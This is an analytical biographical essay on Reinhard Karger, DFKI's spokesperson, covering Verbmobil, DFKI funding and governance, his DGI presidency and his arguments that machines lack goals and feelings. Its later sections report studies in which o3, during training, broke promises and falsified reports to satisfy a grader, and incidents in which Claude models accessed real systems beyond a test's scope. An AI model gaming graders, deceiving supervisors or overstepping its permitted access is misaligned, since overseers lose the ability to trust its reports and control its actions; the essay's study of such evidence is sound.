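# Reinhard Karger: linguist, DFKI spokesperson and commentator on artificial intelligence

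## From linguistics to spokesperson of Germany's AI research center

Reinhard Karger (born 1961) is a German theoretical linguist who joined the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in 1993 and became its corporate spokesperson in 2011. Karger has written long guest articles on artificial intelligence (AI) for the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and served a term as president of the DGI, a professional society for information specialists.

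Linguistics is a relevant background for a DFKI spokesperson. In the 1990s the institute's researchers were trying to build a machine that could translate spoken conversation, a task that requires people who understand how sentences work. Karger worked on that project long before he became the institute's spokesperson.

According to Medientage's *Reinhard Karger*, a speaker profile from a German media congress, Karger studied theoretical linguistics and philosophy in Wuppertal, then worked as an assistant at Saarland University's chair of computational linguistics, the field that writes programs to analyse and produce language. Karger moved to DFKI in Saarbrücken in 1993, became its spokesperson in 2011 and joined the supervisory board in May 2022. The profile also lists transcendental philosophy, the inquiry Kant began into what makes knowledge possible, among the subjects that have occupied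 Karger for 35 years.

Karger's history with DFKI goes back more than thirty years, and he became its spokesperson after the first eighteen. Medientage lists no job title for those earlier years. His surviving publications from the 1990s are research work.

### Who owns DFKI and who pays for it

DFKI is a limited company with a charitable purpose. Hannover Messe's *Intelligente Lösungen für die Wissensgesellschaft*, an exhibitor profile from the industrial trade fair, describes it as a non-profit public-private partnership that dates from 1988. Its main sites are in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt. Its financial volume grew from €56.6 million in 2019 to an estimated €82.8 million in 2022 (DFKI, 2022).

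Companies own most of DFKI. Its *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2021 bis zum 31.12.2021* (2023), the audited accounts for 2021, lists the capital as 40 shares of €52,000 each. Thirty-three shareholders held one share each, or 2.5 percent, and DFKI held the other seven until it could find suitable buyers. Three of the 33 were public bodies, the universities of Kaiserslautern, Bremen and Saarland. Most of the others were firms, including Google, Microsoft, Intel, SAP, BMW and Bosch.

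Most of DFKI's funding, however, is public. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), ranks public grants as the largest source of finance in 2025, ahead of commercial activity. The 22 grants above €10,000 total roughly €71 million. The federal research ministry gave about €25.5 million of that, the economics ministry €9.1 million and the European Commission €8.6 million. Six German states together gave nearly €18 million, each for AI research at a DFKI site within its borders. Intel, one of the shareholders, donated just over €330,000 for basic research.

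DFKI also stated in the register that it has no institutional base funding, the guaranteed yearly budget that a state university has, so its researchers have to keep winning projects. That is strictly true, but the state grants support AI research at a site in general, which makes them fairly close to standing support. DFKI reported in its accounts that in October 2021 the research ministry held out the prospect of €11 million a year, which seven states together planned to match, provided that regular evaluations of the institute went well.

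Karger comments in public on chatbots and the companies that sell them, and some of those companies hold shares in DFKI. Each holds only 2.5 percent, so none can dictate what DFKI tells the press. The ministries probably have more influence, because DFKI depends on project grants and needs politicians to think AI research in Germany is worth funding. Karger's views on technology also match those of DFKI's management, which wrote in the 2021 accounts that approaches combining rule-based and learning methods were gaining importance because they help make AI explainable and reliable. Karger later argued for such hybrid systems in the newspaper. None of this counts against the arguments themselves, but it is a reason not to treat Karger and DFKI as independent sources for them.

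Karger does press work for DFKI and is not formally a lobbyist. The seven people the institute registered as representing its interests to parliament and government include both managing directors but not Karger.

Karger also sits on DFKI's supervisory board, which oversees the management and consists of delegates of the shareholders, the federal government and the states where DFKI has sites. DFKI's current list names 38 members, ten of them from ministries, state governments and universities, and gives Karger's delegating body as KIBG GmbH. KIBG, short for Künstliche Intelligenz Beteiligungen (roughly "artificial intelligence holdings"), is a company in Queidersbach that holds 2.5 percent of DFKI, the same share as Google or SAP. Karger therefore represents a shareholder, not the staff or a ministry. KIBG's managing director, Stephan Busemann, held the seat in 2021. From 2022, Karger both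 spoke for DFKI's management and belonged to the board that supervises it. DFKI's accounts give KIBG's share and address but not its owners, so it is unclear who is behind the company.

### Verbmobil

The speech translation project was called Verbmobil. Wolfgang Wahlster, who headed DFKI for many years, edited the project's concluding volume, *Verbmobil* (2000). In it, he described a system that took in spontaneous speech in German, English or Japanese from any speaker and spoke the translation aloud. The system handled only business conversations about making appointments, planning trips and maintaining computers remotely.

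Spontaneous speech is hard for computers to process because people break off, correct themselves and leave out words, and no punctuation shows where a sentence ends. Verbmobil's builders used two kinds of AI that still divide the field. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to signs with defined meanings, so a person can check each step. A neural network learns patterns from examples paired with the right answers. A training procedure adjusts the network's many numerical weights until its outputs come close to those answers. This procedure uses no handwritten rules and produces none that a person could simply read.

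The first step was speech recognition. Sound alone rarely settles which words a speaker used, so the recogniser produced a graph of candidate words, with several possible paths through it. A language model helped to rank the paths. In its simplest form, such a model estimates how likely a word is from the two words before it, by counting:

P(Tuesday | meet, on) ≈ count("meet on Tuesday") / count("meet on")

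If a three-word sequence never occurred in the training data, the model uses shorter ones. It cannot take into account a word ten places back, even if that word matters. Jochen Peters and Dietrich Klakow, two Philips researchers who wrote a chapter of the Verbmobil volume, tried models that used longer contexts and cut perplexity by 8 percent. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is effectively choosing between at each point. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks trained to predict what comes next in a text, using far longer contexts. They generate whole answers this way, whereas Verbmobil's word-count model mainly helped other components choose between alternatives.

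The next step was prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. In German, "Sie kommen am Montag" ("You are coming on Monday") is a statement if the voice falls at the end and a question if it rises. Verbmobil's prosody module used neural networks and statistical language models to mark accents, phrase boundaries and sentence mood. Another module handled self-corrections such as "on Monday, no, Tuesday". It searched for acoustic signs of a correction, a statistical model estimated which words the speaker had meant to replace, and a parser, which works out grammatical structure, accepted or rejected the result.

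Three parsers then worked on the word graph. One used large grammars that linguists had written in Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, a formalism that treats sentence structure and meaning together. The second was statistical, and the third, a chunk parser, picked out phrases and could cope with fragments. Their results went into a common format for meaning. A discourse component with about 600 ordered rules then resolved the remaining ambiguities, such as what a pronoun referred to or whether the sentence about Monday was a question. The last case combined the two kinds of AI, with a learned classifier judging the pitch of the voice and an explicit rule using that judgment.

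Five translation engines ran side by side:

- Semantic transfer used rules to rewrite the meaning of the source sentence into a form for the target language.
- Statistical translation combined a language model with probabilities, learned from data, for how words and word groups correspond.
- Case-based translation worked from stored examples.
- Substring-based translation learned matching pieces of sentences from a bilingual corpus.
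- Dialogue-act translation identified what the speaker was doing, such as proposing a date, extracted the main facts and filled in a template.

In the last step, the system generated the target sentence and spoke it aloud. For semantic transfer, it built the sentence with the help of the same hand-written grammars it had used for analysis.

Wahlster called Verbmobil a hybrid system, which in 2000 meant that it combined deep processing, a full grammatical analysis, with shallow processing, a quick and partial one. "Deep" did not refer to deep learning, and a shallow method could consist of hand-written rules. Verbmobil also fits the slightly different current meaning of "hybrid", since it joined neural networks to symbolic methods.

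Wahlster reported more than 80 percent approximately correct translations and a 90 percent success rate for dialogue tasks. These are the project's own figures, for narrow subjects, and "approximately correct" is a generous standard. Hans Ulrich Block of Siemens built an engine that learned its translations entirely from a bilingual corpus, and it reached 79 percent on the speech recogniser's output. This result is more telling. It may not come from the same test as the 80 percent figure, but together they suggest that learning from examples could already get close to what the full system achieved.

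It is hard to tell how much of this was Karger's own work. Saarland University's (2024) list of computational linguistics publications credits DFKI's 1997 final report on the first phase to Karger and eleven others. The report covers syntax, semantics, dialogue processing, generation and system architecture, and the entry does not divide the work among the twelve. *Verbmobil* (Karger and Wahlster, 1997), an article in the German journal *KI*, is about the multilingual processing of spontaneous speech. The same pair contributed a chapter on the project's organisation, funding and technical data to the 2000 volume. Judging only from titles and abstracts, Karger seems to have kept an overview of a very large project and explained it to others, which is not far from what a spokesperson does.

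### A change of chief executive, November 2019

A press release of 8 November 2019, which lists Karger as sender and press contact, gives a fair idea of his later job. In it, DFKI (2019) announced that its chief executive, Jana Koehler, and the supervisory board had agreed the day before "by mutual consent" to end her appointment. At its meeting in Berlin, the board named Antonio Krüger, a computer scientist who already led a research group at the institute, as her successor. Koehler was to stay and run a new research department, "Algorithmic Business and Production".

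The release quotes three people, but not Karger. The board's chairman, Hans Aukes, thanks Koehler for excellent work. Koehler mentions very good results "in the first few months" but says "there was clearly too little time for my scientific focus". Krüger thanks the board for its trust. A long paragraph then describes Krüger's career, including the professorship, the company Krüger co-founded and more than 200 publications.

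The release is well crafted. Readers learn in a few lines who is leaving, who is coming and what the departing person will do next, and each person gets a dignified sentence. The only reason given for Koehler's departure as chief executive, after a tenure she herself counted in months, is the wish for more research time. That may well be the whole reason, but both sides agreed on the wording, so the text can't confirm it, nor is it evidence of a quarrel. The board got a new chairman on the same day, Gabriël Clemens of the energy company VSE, and DFKI announced this in a separate release, also with Karger as contact.

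The Koehler release is an institutional statement, for which the spokesperson arranges other people's statements and takes calls afterwards. Karger writes the newspaper articles in the first person and under a byline, so readers can hold Karger to their arguments, which wouldn't make sense for the release.

### Who holds the post now

Karger's position has been less clear since late 2025. When the supervisory board elected a new chairman that November, the release from DFKI (2025) named Andreas Schepers as the contact and gave his title as "Co-Corporate Spokesman", which implies that two people held the role. But a stored copy of DFKI's *Press Contact* from 14 May 2026 lists Karger at the top as corporate spokesman, and Schepers further down as head of communications for the Berlin laboratory.

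DFKI then changed the contact details, though not on every page. In March 2026 it still named Karger as corporate spokesman on the English page for its article about what now matters in AI. By 20 June it listed Schepers there instead, now as "Corporate Spokesman" without the "Co-". In July the release about Clemens still carried Karger's name and title.

No announcement of a handover is known. Schepers most likely took over as first press contact between mid-May and 20 June 2026, but a contact box on a website can change for many reasons, and the available evidence does not establish that Karger retired or left DFKI. In August 2026 the institute still listed him as KIBG's delegate on its supervisory board.

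## The DGI presidency and public work as an AI commentator

While he was DFKI's spokesperson, Karger was also president of the German Society for Information and Knowledge (DGI), from May 2014 to June 2017 according to Medientage. *Deutsche Gesellschaft für Informationswissenschaft und Informationspraxis*, an entry in the international library name database VIAF, describes the DGI as the society for documentalists, librarians, archivists and other information professionals. They index and retrieve information for others, and search engines have taken over part of that work.

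### What the DGI does, and its changes of name

The society publishes a journal, runs conferences and courses, and helps write technical standards for its field. It also campaigns for information literacy, the ability to find information and judge its quality. It does all this on a small scale. DGI's *Jahresbericht 2020* (2022), its annual report, lists two office staff, a board of eight and twelve online courses with 81 participants in all.

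The DGI began as the German Society for Documentation. The historical entry *Deutsche Gesellschaft für Dokumentation (DGD)*, from Hamburg's technical university (TUHH), lists Hugo Krüss, head of the Prussian State Library, among the initiators and dates the society's re-establishment to 1948. "Documentation" meant describing reports, patents and articles so that specialists could find them, which mattered a great deal before computers could search full texts. The society later became the German Society for Information Science and Information Practice, and the imprint of its journal, DGI's *Information Wissenschaft & Praxis*, still used that name in early 2013. The society had adopted its present name by the time DGI (2015) reported on its 2014 school and education work.

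The word "knowledge" probably came from a programme older than Karger's presidency. In *Exklusiv-Interview mit Prof. Dr. Stefan Gradmann*, Klocke (2010) asked Gradmann, then the society's president, about its aims. Gradmann said that the main problem in the 1980s and 1990s had been access to information. By 2010 people could collect almost any amount of it, and the harder task was to select what deserved to count as knowledge. A new position paper accordingly described the DGI as the society of "Information and Knowledge Professionals".

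### The presidency, 2014 to 2017

Karger took over a society that was short of members and money. Gradmann had put the membership at about 1,000 and said that the DGI needed, above all, new sources of income to keep going. At the end of 2020 it had 496 members. (Gradmann also said that roughly 90 percent were small and medium-sized companies and 10 percent individuals. In 2020, 414 of the 496 were individuals, so Gradmann may simply have swapped the two.)

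Karger's term lies between those two counts, and nothing shows how much of the loss occurred during it. Most of the causes the DGI listed were beyond any president's control. Members from the documentation era were retiring or dying, and companies were closing their information departments. Publicly funded licences gave libraries online access to specialist journals, which made free copies of the DGI's own journal a weaker reason to join. The society admitted that dissatisfaction with its services might also have contributed.

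Vice-president Luzian Weisel did much of the DGI's documented work in Karger's first year. Baden-Württemberg was preparing new school curricula for 2016 that treated "information and knowledge" as basic skills, and would need to train some 27,000 teachers at academic secondary schools alone. Weisel represented the DGI at a meeting called by the state's science ministry in May 2014. At the Learntec education fair in 2014 and 2015, he urged officials to involve the society's experts from the start. The DGI also held a forum in Wittenberg in 2015, with talks on privacy, self-tracking and an open index of the web.

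Karger's *Perspektiven und Positionen der DGI* (2016), a four-page article in the society's journal, was his own programmatic statement. It was a plea, according to its subtitle, and judging by its title it argued for what the society should stand for. Karger's *Stabwechsel in der Redaktion* (2017) is a one-page note about a change of editor at the journal. Marlies Ockenfeld had edited the journal in 2013 and Margarita Reibel-Felten was editor-in-chief by 2020, so the note probably marked the handover between them.

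Ockenfeld succeeded Karger as DGI president. The journal's imprint from late 2017 lists her in the post, which she held until December 2021, when the members elected Monika Hagedorn-Saupe, a museum researcher, according to the society's news column *Aus der DGI*. Since Karger's presidency, AI has become a regular subject at the DGI. The 2019 Wittenberg forum covered AI and education, and in October 2025 DGI members took part in a workshop on teaching information literacy in particular subjects now that students use AI.

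### Juries and ambassador posts

Karger has also collected a number of honorary posts, which Medientage lists:

- For more than ten years he sat on the jury of "Ausgezeichnete Orte" ("Excellent Places"), a competition for innovative projects.
- The campaign behind it, "Germany – Land of Ideas", promotes the country as a place of innovation and has had Karger as an ambassador since June 2019.
- In 2020 he joined the jury of the German Mobility Award, a prize for new ideas in transport.
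- Since February 2017 he has been a MINT ambassador for Saarland. MINT is the German counterpart of STEM, and the job is to interest people in science and technology.
- In March 2018 he became one of 100 fellows of the federal competence center for the cultural and creative industries, and he judges two competitions for creative businesses, Kreativsonar and Kreativpiloten.

These suggest that organisers of public competitions trust Karger to judge and promote new technology, which fits his job as DFKI spokesperson, though none of them is a research distinction.

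### The 2019 lecture

In November 2017 Karger gave an interview to the audio magazine of eco, the German internet industry's association. In the English version, dotmagazine's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he defined AI as "the digitization of the human capacity for knowledge". He said "we", meaning DFKI, and used almost the same words on a slide in 2019. The definition is easy to remember but very broad. It would cover a route planner or a tax program, and it leaves open whether the machine itself knows anything.

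Karger's lecture *Künstliche Intelligenz + Mensch* (subtitled "Unbeatable together!" in translation), whose slides are dated 30 April 2019, opens with DFKI's own figures and charts on the AI boom. One figure is the number of active American AI start-ups, which had grown 2.1-fold in three years. The lecture then distinguishes strong from weak AI. In Karger's account, strong AI aims to create something comprehensive and humanlike, ultimately with machine consciousness. He compares it to the homunculus, the artificial little man of legend. Weak AI works on particular abilities and builds digital assistants that help people reach their own goals. The labels on the slide comparing the two apparently associate strong AI with Hollywood and weak AI with a "billion-euro market".

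This makes strong AI sound sillier than it needs to be, because it ties capability to consciousness. A system might do nearly all the intellectual work that people do without being conscious of anything, so rejecting the homunculus leaves open how capable machines will become.

Karger was frank about errors in the lecture. One slide gives pattern recognition a smiling face and understanding in context an unhappy one, which was fair in 2019 but is outdated now that language models have improved. Others cover bias, false positives (the system sees something that isn't there) and false negatives (it misses something that is). Karger also showed the news from January 2018 that a system from the Chinese company Alibaba had beaten people in a Stanford reading test, beside a passage from the test about whether Luther really posted his theses on the church door. Every answer in that test is a stretch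 of text from the passage, so a program can score well by locating the right words, which is much less than the headlines implied.

The most detailed example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Karger quoted the preliminary report of the American accident investigators. The car's sensors detected the woman about six seconds before impact, and the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to avoid erratic driving, and relied on the human operator to step in. The system could not alert the operator, who had been glancing down and began to brake only after the impact.

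Could the car still have stopped? Karger worked it out with the rule of thumb that German learner drivers use for emergency braking, with the speed in km/h and the result in metres:

braking distance ≈ (speed ÷ 10)² ÷ 2 = 6.923² ÷ 2 ≈ 24.0 m

The car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, or 69.23 km/h. The slide gives the distance it would cover in 1.3 seconds as 21.63 m/s × 1.3 = 28.1 m, which would leave four metres to spare. But 69.23 km/h is 19.23 m/s, not 21.63 m/s, so the distance is only 25.0 m and the margin about one metre, provided that the brakes take effect immediately. Karger's point still holds, though narrowly, and even a car that stopped slightly too late would have hit the woman at a far lower speed.

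The case is an odd choice for a talk with this title. The person and the machine did work together, and the arrangement failed because each depended on the other at the wrong moment. Rather than showing that the combination is "unbeatable", the example supports the more modest claim that it is only as good as the way engineers divide the work.

### The 2020 afterword

A year later, in *deep future*, his afterword to the science-fiction anthology *Wie künstlich ist Intelligenz?* ("How Artificial Is Intelligence?"), Karger praised stories that stay within what scientists consider possible. That excludes aliens, time travel, the clairvoyants of the film *Minority Report* and conscious machines. "Machines cannot have consciousness. Full stop," he wrote, adding that they have no will, no greed for power and no goals of their own. The afterword doesn't argue for these claims.

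Most of the text consists of questions about what could happen inside the boundary. Karger asks whether carers will have time for people again if robots do the lifting, and whether the old will live longer in their own homes. He also asks whether cities will still have cars if self-driving buses come so often that nobody waits. In the best of these scenarios, cameras cover all public space and software reliably identifies people and what they are doing. Crime falls, as the authorities promised, and citizens feel safer rather than watched. "Will we miss civil liberties?" he asks. The question works because there is still something to worry about even if the technology succeeds completely.

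Karger closes with a principle from the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI, which cautions against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities. This seems to conflict with his "full stop" a few pages earlier. The two are compatible if consciousness is an inner life that makes no difference to performance, and so is not a capability. The conflict is harder to resolve for goals, because pursuing a goal over many steps is a capability.

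### Karger in the press

The newspaper articles are the most prominent part of this record. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, one of Germany's leading national dailies, has printed three long guest articles by Karger. *Machine Intelligence and Human Uniqueness* appeared on 2 January 2024. The second article followed in January 2025 and is most likely the text that DFKI keeps on its website in German under a title that means "What now matters in artificial intelligence". *The Brain is not the Benchmark — Humans are* appeared on 12 January 2026, on page 18 in the digital economy section, for the seventieth anniversary of AI as a discipline. All three are signed opinion pieces, whereas in the eco interview he answered questions about the field on behalf of the institute.

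DFKI's documented answers to the question that has drawn most attention, whether AI could wipe out humanity, come from its chief executives. Wahlster told the German IT weekly Computerwoche (2015) that it was science fiction to claim AI could become independent and threaten humanity. In March 2025 the Bavarian news service BR24 asked whether AI was killing our future, and Krüger said no. Saarland University (2025) summarised that interview with his remark that AI offers great potential for creating value in Europe, which is a reason to want AI but does not address whether it is safe. Karger's closest statement from before the newspaper articles is the line about machines without greed for power. He has no known comment on calls for a pause in AI development.

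Other interviews went to researchers. The regional broadcaster SR invited the machine ethicist Kevin Baum to talk about AI in medicine (Saarland University, 2025). When a diplomatic magazine interviewed Krüger, DFKI's announcement listed Karger as the press contact, which is normal for a spokesperson. Karger is a practised explainer of AI who has had regular space in a major newspaper since 2024, but this evidence does not justify calling him a leading voice in the German debate.

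### The double role

A spokesperson at a research institute can ask the people who build the systems, and Karger had worked on one himself. This background helps most with questions of fact, such as what a reading test measures or why a car failed to brake. Readers can also check factual statements, as the error in the braking calculation shows.

The difficulty lies in judgments about what matters and what deserves money. Karger told the 2019 audience that DFKI depends on projects, and the message that weak AI is a huge market and strong AI is a film plot suits such an institute well. His doubts about conscious machines may be right, but they don't conflict with his employer's interests, so they deserve no extra credit for candour.

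Even Karger's criticism of AI tends to lead back to DFKI. The slides covered the Uber crash, then synthetic data, which is generated by computer to train and test AI, and the DFKI department in Saarbrücken that works on it. In the afterword, Karger conceded that nobody can verify how neural networks behave and that they perpetuate prejudice. He expected the remedy to come from hard academic work, "relevant investments" in research and hybrid systems, which DFKI researches. Karger may well believe all of this, since people usually join institutes whose approach they find convincing.

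DFKI does not seem to require its staff to take the same public position. Daniel Sonntag, one of its scientific directors, told Müller in *We’re Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards* that society is using highly capable systems before it has proper oversight of them. Much like Karger, Sonntag defends "weak AI" and expects symbolic methods to survive, but he is still worried. A scientific director is probably freer to say so than the institute's spokesperson.

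## What Karger says machines lack

Karger bases his case for treating AI as a tool on a comparison between people and machines. He worked most of it out in *Machine Intelligence and Human Uniqueness*, a January 2024 newspaper article. The article gives reasons for claims that the 2020 afterword only stated, then draws moral and legal conclusions from those reasons.

### From the nine-month-old to the machine

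The argument starts with babies. Human and chimpanzee newborns develop in much the same way for the first few weeks. According to Michael Tomasello, an American psychologist who has compared apes with young children, the decisive difference appears towards the end of the first year, in what he calls the "nine-month revolution". Around then, a child begins to follow a parent's gaze and to learn that people direct their actions at things. When a father points at a dog, for example, the child looks too, and they attend to it together. Tomasello calls this a scene of joint attention.

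The child then makes an inference that Karger finds astonishing. It feels its own wishes and intentions directly, notices that the father's face and voice refer to the same dog, and concludes that something similar is happening in him. Children begin to take another person's perspective in this way before they can speak. Following Tomasello, Karger regards this ability as unique to humans and necessary for social intelligence.

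A further precondition is felt experience, such as what fear or desire is like for the person who has it. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia. Karger says people use their own feelings as a guide to everyone else's. Someone who has been afraid can guess what a frightened person will do next by assuming that two people with the same goal would act alike. He adds that nobody can observe another person's qualia from outside, even with a brain-computer interface, which only locates patterns of activity in the brain.

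An eye-tracking system can process a pointing gesture and work out the likely target, but in Karger's view it does not take part in the scene. Machines feel nothing, so words like hope, fear and pleasure do not apply to them. They have no intentions or plans, set themselves no goals and have no will to pursue any. They also lack a first-person perspective from which to imagine someone else's. When a machine selects one action over another, it only weights the alternatives.

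Tomasello's research supports Karger's claim about people. It compares children with apes and explains how children come to understand others. But it can't show that understanding others in this way is the only way to predict what people want or will do, and a machine might do so in a way that no animal has. Karger's claim about machines has no comparable evidence behind it, and he mostly asserts it.

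### The self that other people call into being

A year later, in *Chatbots are not conversation partners*, Karger (2025) returned to the infant and gave language a larger role. He criticized the picture of the self that Western culture inherited from Descartes, in which a finished self sits inside a person and looks out at a world of objects and other people, whom it encounters mostly as obstacles. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas divides the history of philosophy into three successive paradigms: metaphysics, the philosophy of the subject and the philosophy of language. The shift to the third, known as the linguistic turn, made language and social exchange the starting point for explaining thought and the self.

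Karger applies this to infancy. Parents spend months touching, looking at and talking to a baby that cannot answer. They say "you" to it as though somebody were already there, and this helps it become somebody. The self therefore develops "from the outside in". Adults have no conscious access to this process, which may be why the older picture seems natural. Karger takes the sequence of paradigms from Habermas and again draws on Tomasello for the account of infancy, but the application to AI is his own.

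Being addressed cannot be enough, though. People say "you" to chatbots and the chatbots answer as "I", yet Karger would not accept that a self is forming. On his account, the baby has a body that needs air, food and closeness, which the chatbot lacks. So the 2025 argument still depends on the felt experience from the 2024 one.

Karger wants machines to become "partners" in discussion (the quotation marks are his), provided that their output comes to be based on reasons instead of word probabilities. But he treats their inability to feel, to need anything or to form bonds as a fundamental difference that no redesign would remove.

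### No conscience, no rights, many rules

Karger understands morality as a restraint on drives. He quotes Freud's remark that "ethics is a restriction of the drives" and Hume's view that morality would lose its influence on conduct if people felt no warmth towards virtue and no disgust at vice. From Tomasello he takes the idea that people internalise their group's resistance to greed and test a demand by asking whether it would still seem fair from the other side. A machine has no greed to hold back and cannot see anything from the other side. Karger concludes that there can be no machine morality and that moral demands on a machine make no sense.

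He also concludes that machines cannot suffer and so have no rights of their own, not even a right to electricity. In his view, people may take them apart, melt them down and reuse the material. He places ethical demands about AI on developers, providers, users and regulators.

Karger's conclusions about duties and about rights need different premises, which he does not separate. A baby or a dog cannot answer to moral demands, but it can suffer, and most people think that this gives it a claim on them. Perspective-taking therefore matters for whether machines have duties, while feeling matters for whether anyone can wrong them. Legal rights require neither. A company such as DFKI feels nothing but can own property and sign contracts. Parliaments could give machines a similar status, but manufacturers might then pass their liability on to their products. That would be a good reason not to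 do it, and it fits Karger's insistence on human responsibility.

Karger proposes steering machines with very detailed specifications and laws, because he thinks conscience cannot steer them. The German constitution guarantees a general freedom of action, so people may do whatever the law does not forbid. Karger warns against extending this principle to machines as a shortcut, because they differ so much from people in strength, endurance and speed. A machine may easily exploit a gap in the rules that a person could barely exploit. He fears that without detailed rules, a single optimization criterion could lead to "social disaster".

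He gives no example, but one would be a hospital program whose sole aim is to shorten the waiting list. Without malice or feelings of any kind, it could do so by turning away the patients who need the longest treatment.

This warning fits poorly with Karger's remark in the same article that his argument has the welcome benefit of freeing people from marketing promises and from "visually stunning dystopia". The remark is fair about films in which robots come to hate their makers. But the disaster he describes is also a dystopia, though a less spectacular one, and it resembles what many AI safety researchers worry about.

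### Whether a dangerous system needs wishes

Karger is right that nobody has shown a machine choosing its own goals out of desire. But training can give a system something that works like a goal without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers hope the model learns to do the task, but it may instead learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. The two outcomes look identical from outside as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

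Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded some behaviour X while OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the researchers compared how often X occurred:

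gap = R(grader wants X, leadership does not) − R(leadership wants X, grader does not)

R is the share of runs in which the model does X. A gap near zero means the model favours neither party's wishes, and a large positive gap means it sides with the grader. The documents never described how AI models behave, because a copy that read such descriptions might just imitate them. The researchers also kept the grader's wishes out of the task instructions, because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test.

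They first tried the method on models they had trained to please one known party, and it usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

Then they applied it to four stages of a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without safety training. They began with trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

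The more serious test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete the assignment only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
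| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues illustrate it with a transcript in which the late version wrote that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It concluded that the honest answer would fail the tests, then made the promise and broke it.

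o3 need not have longed for approval to do any of this. Neither OpenAI nor, in Karger's sense, o3 chose the aim. Yet the model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about what the grader would accept, as one would expect from something that pursues a goal. Karger's account does not allow for a goal that a system neither feels nor sets for itself. The transcript is also difficult to reconcile with his claim about perspective-taking, because working out what a judge will accept is a large part of what perspective-taking does for people, whatever inner experience the machine may lack.

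The researchers claim this result only for the kinds of coding task they tested, and the versions of o3 without safety training were not the ones the public used. A broken promise in a test environment is also far less serious than a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also covers four real incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists complaints against the company, including a letter to the US Congress calling such incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from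 the letter.

The misconfiguration explanation fits Karger's view fairly well, since people set up the test badly and people have to answer for it. It does not apply to the British case in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had switched off the usual safeguards and deliberately left the internet on when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Somebody is still responsible for the test setup, but nobody had asked for what the model did.

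Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the current risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger points out in a post about the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training meant to give models the right aims, and they considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. The review was fairly lightweight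 and relied on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Unlike Karger, who takes comfort from what machines are, METR's reviewers take comfort from what the models cannot yet do, and that reason gets weaker with every better model. Anthropic itself lists among the report's limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

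The evidence therefore undermines the inference from "machines have no will" to "dystopias are mere spectacle". It does not contradict Karger's view that responsibility lies with people, and it makes the warning about a single criterion look better founded than it did in 2024, since a grader's score is such a criterion. But it complicates the remedy, because a model that has learned to satisfy whoever is checking will follow a rule where it expects a check and may not follow it elsewhere. Detailed rules for machines would need equally detailed supervision, or systems whose reasoning people can inspect, which Karger hopes hybrid systems will provide.

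### Whether anyone knows that machines feel nothing

The claim that machines cannot suffer does not depend on how they behave, so the o3 experiments are not evidence for or against it. Karger's main argument for it is that there is no promising approach to explaining the mental in physical terms. But without an explanation of how a brain produces pain, nobody can prove that a chip doesn't. In the 2025 article Karger concedes that we do not know how the self and its consciousness arise from the body.

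The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a better case for Karger's side than Karger does. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth disputes the common assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our being living organisms. On this view, a program that reproduced what a brain computes would still lack what consciousness depends on. This gives a reason to think a chatbot feels nothing, and it fits Karger's emphasis on bodily need. But Seth's conclusion is more cautious than Karger's. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the current path and more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

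Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and a large group of philosophers and scientists take the other approach in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). They use scientific theories of consciousness to derive features that an engineer can look for in a machine. One such theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, and a computer could be arranged the same way. The group does not claim that finding this arrangement would prove the system conscious, but it would raise the probability by an amount that depends on how much one trusts the theory. The approach is best supported by theories on which the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, which Seth denies.

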